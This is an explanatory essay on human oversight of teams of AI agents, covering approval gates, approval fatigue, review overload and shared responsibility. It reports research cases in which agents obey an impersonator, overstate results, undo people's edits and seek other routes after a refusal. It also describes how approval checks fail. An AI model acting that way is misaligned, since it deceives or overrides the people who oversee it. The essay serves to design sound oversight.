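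A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible under the conditions described, but these case reports do not measure how often it happens. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt. A report of an agent resisting an attack is also weak evidence that it would resist the next one. The agents had unusually broad access, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions, so a more restricted agent might have done less damage.

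People can also misread the cause of an incident. Two agents once seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and a worried owner shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers told two agents to keep replying to each other, the exchange lasted at least nine days.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had no reliable way to represent whom they served and what they owed everyone else, and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most recently, urgently or forcefully. This interpretation is based on a few cases, but it suggests a check that software can make without relying on the agent. If a message signed "Ruth" asks the charity's agent to release the budget, the harness can compare the sending account's permanent ID with Ruth's before the agent acts, whichever channel the message came through.

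## How can people oversee several agents working at once?

The charity's harness can confirm that a request to release the budget came from Ruth's account, but a person has to judge whether releasing the money is a good idea. When several agents are working at once, that person may face dozens of such questions an hour while trying to do other work.

People also mean different things by control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two Reddit communities. In one, people who ran their own agents mostly discussed control as permissions, limits and ways to undo an action. In the other, which was about a social network for agents, people discussed control more as trust and responsibility for what an agent posted. A small team needs the practical controls first, but it also has to decide who is responsible for the result.

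### Four kinds of oversight work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 and sorted what the developers did into four tasks.

| Task | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Wrote standing instructions; listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked, and sometimes another team had set it up |
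| Planning together | Drafted a plan with the agent; split the job into small parts; wrote a key piece of code themselves | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
| Watching live | Glanced at logs; noticed unusually long runs | The agent's stated reasons did not always match its actions |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changes; ran tests; asked for corrections | They didn't know the code well, and each correction could alter other parts |

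Most of the developers never deliberately watched an agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because they had already split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. Correcting an agent midway tended to fail, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

Planning took more effort because agents interpret incomplete instructions literally. One developer imagined asking for a program to plan a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write a program for exactly that trip, whereas an experienced programmer would let the user choose how long to stop.

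The developers discussed reviewing more than any other task, and they used four shortcuts for it. They checked the agent's plan instead of its work, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed, and deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, which seems fair, but each can fail in a predictable way. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests can miss important cases. One developer felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, although models often make the same errors.

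The interviews show how people oversee agents but not how many of the agents' mistakes they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Watching agents live probably matters more now that they often work for hours.

### How much attention six agents need

Suppose six agents each ask for approval ten times an hour, and a proper check takes two minutes. The person overseeing them needs

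6 × 10 × 2 = 120 minutes of attention an hour.

Working without a break, one person can check 30 of the 60 requests that arrive each hour. The other 30 join a queue, so after an eight-hour day 240 requests are waiting, which is another full day's work. The person can keep up only by halving the time spent on each check or by approving half the requests unread.

Sharing the work among four people would still take half of each person's time. If Ruth can spare 15 minutes an hour, she can check seven requests properly, so the agents would have to ask almost 90% less often. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that requests arrive evenly and that Ruth loses no time switching between them.

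### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the program's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

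In a test with dangerous commands, people blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the software company Hyrax's account of Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Someone overseeing the six agents above would pass 50 requests within the first hour.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%, and let the other 116 through. Its rate stayed steady. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic approval the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the comparison. Recognising a destructive command is also a narrower skill than judging whether the charity should accept a contract.

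Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. People seem to intervene more when they judge a whole proposal than when they judge a single command, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because a plan contains more to disagree with.

Clearer displays do not necessarily make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in an agent's long record of its work. With a new interface, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This confidence could do harm if it leads people to stop checking sooner.

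People also judge agents' work by how it looks, so the most dangerous mistakes may be in work that looks finished. In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often decided whether a program needed more checking by whether it visibly worked, and a failure could make them pay attention again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people treated fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

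### Designing an approval gate

A gate needs settings for what triggers it, who owns it, what the owner sees, and what happens if the owner refuses or doesn't reply. Suppose one of the charity's agents tries to order 100 water tests beyond the 400 in the budget, at £45 each.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways to decide when an assistant needs a person's approval, using a simulated day: the person approves every action, the assistant asks when it is unsure, or the person sets standing rules beforehand. Approving everything causes the overload described above, and an agent may be confident when it should be unsure. Standing rules are therefore the best starting point for actions that people can foresee. The charity could require approval for anything that spends money, contacts outsiders, affects someone's safety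 or can't be undone, and let agents edit drafts freely as long as the folder keeps old versions.

A rule about single actions may not limit their combined effect. If the charity requires approval only for orders above £500, an agent could place ten orders of £450 and spend £4,500 without asking anyone. The rule should cover the running total.

Tomasz should own this gate because he keeps the budget, and Ruth should be his named deputy. In the simulated archaeology teams, gates helped the team of three most when its members had first agreed on who knew what.

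*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

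Tomasz should therefore see the effect of the order: "These 100 extra tests cost £4,500 and raise the laboratory budget from £18,000 to £22,500. They can't be refunded after Friday." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. Tomasz also needs to see the reason for the order, its source and any earlier orders that count towards the total.

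*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) sets up a comparison between two ways of arranging this evidence. Some reviewers see an agent's history in chronological order, while others see the same facts organised around their combined consequences. The second arrangement would make it easier to recognise the ten small orders as one large purchase.

When a person refuses an agent's request, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that this helps if the person objected only to the method, but feels like overreach if they objected to the aim. When Tomasz refuses, he should therefore be able to choose between "find another way" and "stop trying to buy more tests". If he chooses the second, software should block further orders.

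An agent should never treat silence as approval to spend money. If nobody replies, the request could go to Ruth after four hours and expire after a day, since circumstances may have changed by then. Meanwhile, the agent can work on something else. For some decisions, though, waiting is dangerous. If nobody confirms on the morning of a sampling visit that the river is low enough, the system should cancel the visit and tell the fieldworkers.

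An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once with automatic approval, but switches back to approving each review himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

### Does targeted intervention beat constant approval?

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) varied how often a group of agents received guidance. The agents carried out machine-learning research and wrote papers about it, working through 23 stages on each of ten topics. The table shows five of the seven arrangements. Quality is scored from 1 to 10 and averaged over the runs that produced a valid paper. A paper needed at least 5 to be accepted.

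| When guidance arrived | Stages covered | Valid papers (of 10) | Average quality | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six important decisions | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted guidance consistently beats both full autonomy and step-by-step approval. They report an acceptance rate of 87.5% when people guided six important decisions and 50% when people had to approve every stage. Those rates leave out runs that didn't produce a valid paper. Across all ten topics, the rates are 70% and 50%, a difference of two papers, which could easily be chance.

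It is also unclear why guidance at every stage should do worse, since it covers the same six decisions and mostly adds approvals. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals add noise. But each arrangement was run only once per topic, and a run's results can depend on a single unlucky choice. The saving in effort is uncertain too, because the paper's table lists 6 interventions against 23, while its text gives 19 against 29.

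No people took part in these runs. The interventions came from scripts, which don't get tired, so the experiment can't show whether a person would be more careful with fewer requests. It does show that one well-placed intervention can be useful. On a topic comparing eight ways of testing a model, the agents working alone wrote a paper in which all eight had exactly the same result. The automatic check for invented figures passed the numbers because they were real. The scripted guidance told the agents to make sure the methods could produce different results, and the next version reported differences.

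Timing also affected which problems guidance could fix. Guidance only before the experiments and guidance only after them each led to three accepted papers. With early guidance, people could shrink an experiment that was too large to finish, but they could not stop the agents from overstating its results. Late guidance could correct those claims but not supply missing evidence.

*PaperClaw* (2026) describes another research system in which a guided run and an autonomous run both scored 7.0. Another autonomous run, which stalled before producing any results, scored 3.0. The topics differed, so this is weak evidence for giving priority to stuck agents.

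Liu and colleagues' system can also learn when to interrupt. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it, and less often where the researcher usually approves. This could save the researcher a lot of attention, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue. In that case, the system would remove the checks that the researcher had stopped doing properly.

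### Do agents know when to ask?

Ruth would need far fewer gates if agents asked for help only when they needed it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, such as how short a racing car's pit stop must be to count as "quick". An agent could not reliably guess this information, but it could ask for it.

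The table gives the results for the database tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all the information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
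| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. These pass rates are low partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that resolves each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, would resolve all four only 14% of the time (0.61⁴).

Trinh and colleagues use a score that penalizes agents for asking about everything. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where R is the share of gaps resolved and P is the share of questions that hit a gap. An agent that resolved 80% of the gaps but hit one with only 8% of its questions would score 14.5%.

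A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the human who answered questions. It gave the missing information if a question targeted one of the gaps, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". A real colleague might work out what a vague question meant, but might also be busy or give a wrong answer. The models tested date from early 2026, and several newer ones have replaced them. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which also raised its pass rate, so this weakness is not permanent.

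Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Most of the questions became apparent only during the work. The charity's agents would still have questions after a careful planning session with Ines, so she has to be reachable while they work.

### When review can't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical head had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

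The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The total number of changes grew a lot over the same period, so the next table starts from 100 changes and combines these shares with that growth to show how the number of reviews changed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
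| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before, but approvals without comments nearly tripled, and the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers filled much of this gap, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

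The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but it reveals little about slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. People may also reverse fewer mistakes if fewer people are looking for them. He and colleagues studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. They recommend setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review.

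### Working on the same file at the same time

Overseeing an agent is harder when the person is also changing its work. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed ten professional designers sharing a canvas in Figma, a design program, with an agent whose every step they could see. Seeing the steps helped the designers spot misunderstandings early and prepare the next part. "I just see it creating a button," one said, contrasting this with reading a paragraph of explanation.

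Once the designers joined in, however, the agent could not tell which changes on the canvas were theirs. It sometimes misread or reversed their edits, and they became reluctant to intervene. Son and colleagues then built an agent that tracked people's actions and judged whether each one required a change to the agent's plan or was separate work. Twelve designers used it over two days and worked at the same time as the agent in about a third of 255 exchanges. The two agents appeared in separate studies, so these results do not directly test the effect of tracking.

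Ines could mark the fieldwork section as hers before she edits it, and the harness could block the drafting agent's changes until she releases it. Otherwise the agent may restore a sampling date that she has just removed for safety reasons.

### Messages that people can follow

Six agents that each post a 200-word update ten times an hour produce 12,000 words an hour. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need 50 minutes to read them, or five minutes if each update were 20 words. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people wanted a high-level overview from which they could open the details. That seems a better default than a full transcript or a bare summary.

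Fast messages also make it hard for people to get a turn. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, designed group discussions for students and several agents in which everyone could post ideas for the first 90 seconds. After that, participants took turns one at a time, with no time limit. The trial, with 45 students, tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much this rule helped. But a person who types slowly gains more from a reserved turn than an agent does. In the charity's chat, agents could hold routine updates until the top of the hour and interrupt only for a gate.

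### What two sets of guidance recommend

Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, offer 24 guidelines for agents, the people working with them, team designers and organisations. They drew on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers, then refined the list with ten more experts, who judged whether the guidelines were relevant, clear and useful for generating ideas. This is a sensible way to test a checklist, but it doesn't show that teams following the guidelines make fewer mistakes.

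*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, is an analytical framework, not an experiment. It concentrates on interactions between agents and on who has the power to intervene. If one organisation runs every agent, it can stop any of them. If several organisations share a platform, each depends on rules they have agreed. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. Ruth can halt the charity's own agents, but if one of them negotiates with the laboratory's agent, she has no power over the laboratory's side. She would need a contract term, such as one that makes no order binding until Tomasz confirms it.

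Some of this advice has support from studies of people or agents, while some still rests on expert judgement.

| Advice | Source | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| Break tasks down together with the agent | Yurrita and colleagues | Developers report doing this; the interviews did not measure its effect on errors |
| Let people see what agents are doing | Yurrita and colleagues | It helped designers find moments to contribute; a new display sped up error-finding without improving accuracy |
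| Keep messages direct and about actions | Yurrita and colleagues | People dislike long explanations; the effect on mistakes is unclear |
| Audit the team periodically | Yurrita and colleagues | Anthropic's dangerous-command test shows that an audit can reveal poor checking, not that audits cure it |
| Work out who can intervene before deploying agents | Australian report | Untested as a way to prevent failures |

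### When several people could have objected

Adding reviewers can weaken oversight if each relies on the others to check. Suppose the charity sends each request to Ruth, Tomasz and Ines, and lets it go ahead if nobody objects within an hour. If each of them independently catches 70% of bad requests, together they catch 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. But if each assumes the others are checking and catches only 30%, together they catch 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, which is less than one careful person would catch alone. The percentages are invented, but research on bystanders gives good reason to expect reviewers to try somewhat less hard when they share the job.

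The charity can keep the benefit of several reviewers by giving each a different question. For the order of extra tests, Tomasz would confirm that the money is there, and Ines that the tests are useful. Ruth would make the final decision once both had answered. Anyone could object to any part, but objections would not replace the assigned checks.

Each person's responsibility should depend on what they knew and could do. If Tomasz approves the order without opening the budget, he is responsible for that. If Ines knows that the laboratory closes in August and says nothing, she bears some responsibility even though the money was not hers to approve. If Ruth set up the gate so that silence counted as consent, she is partly responsible for the failure, however careless the others were. An agent acting as safety lead may catch the mistake, but it can't repay the money or answer to the foundation.

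A name on an approval is also poor evidence of responsibility if the person had no real chance to check. If someone who receives 60 requests an hour misses a dangerous one, both they and whoever decided that one person could handle 60 have made a mistake. The charity's record of each decision should therefore show who approved it, what evidence they had, who else raised a concern, and how many other requests were waiting.
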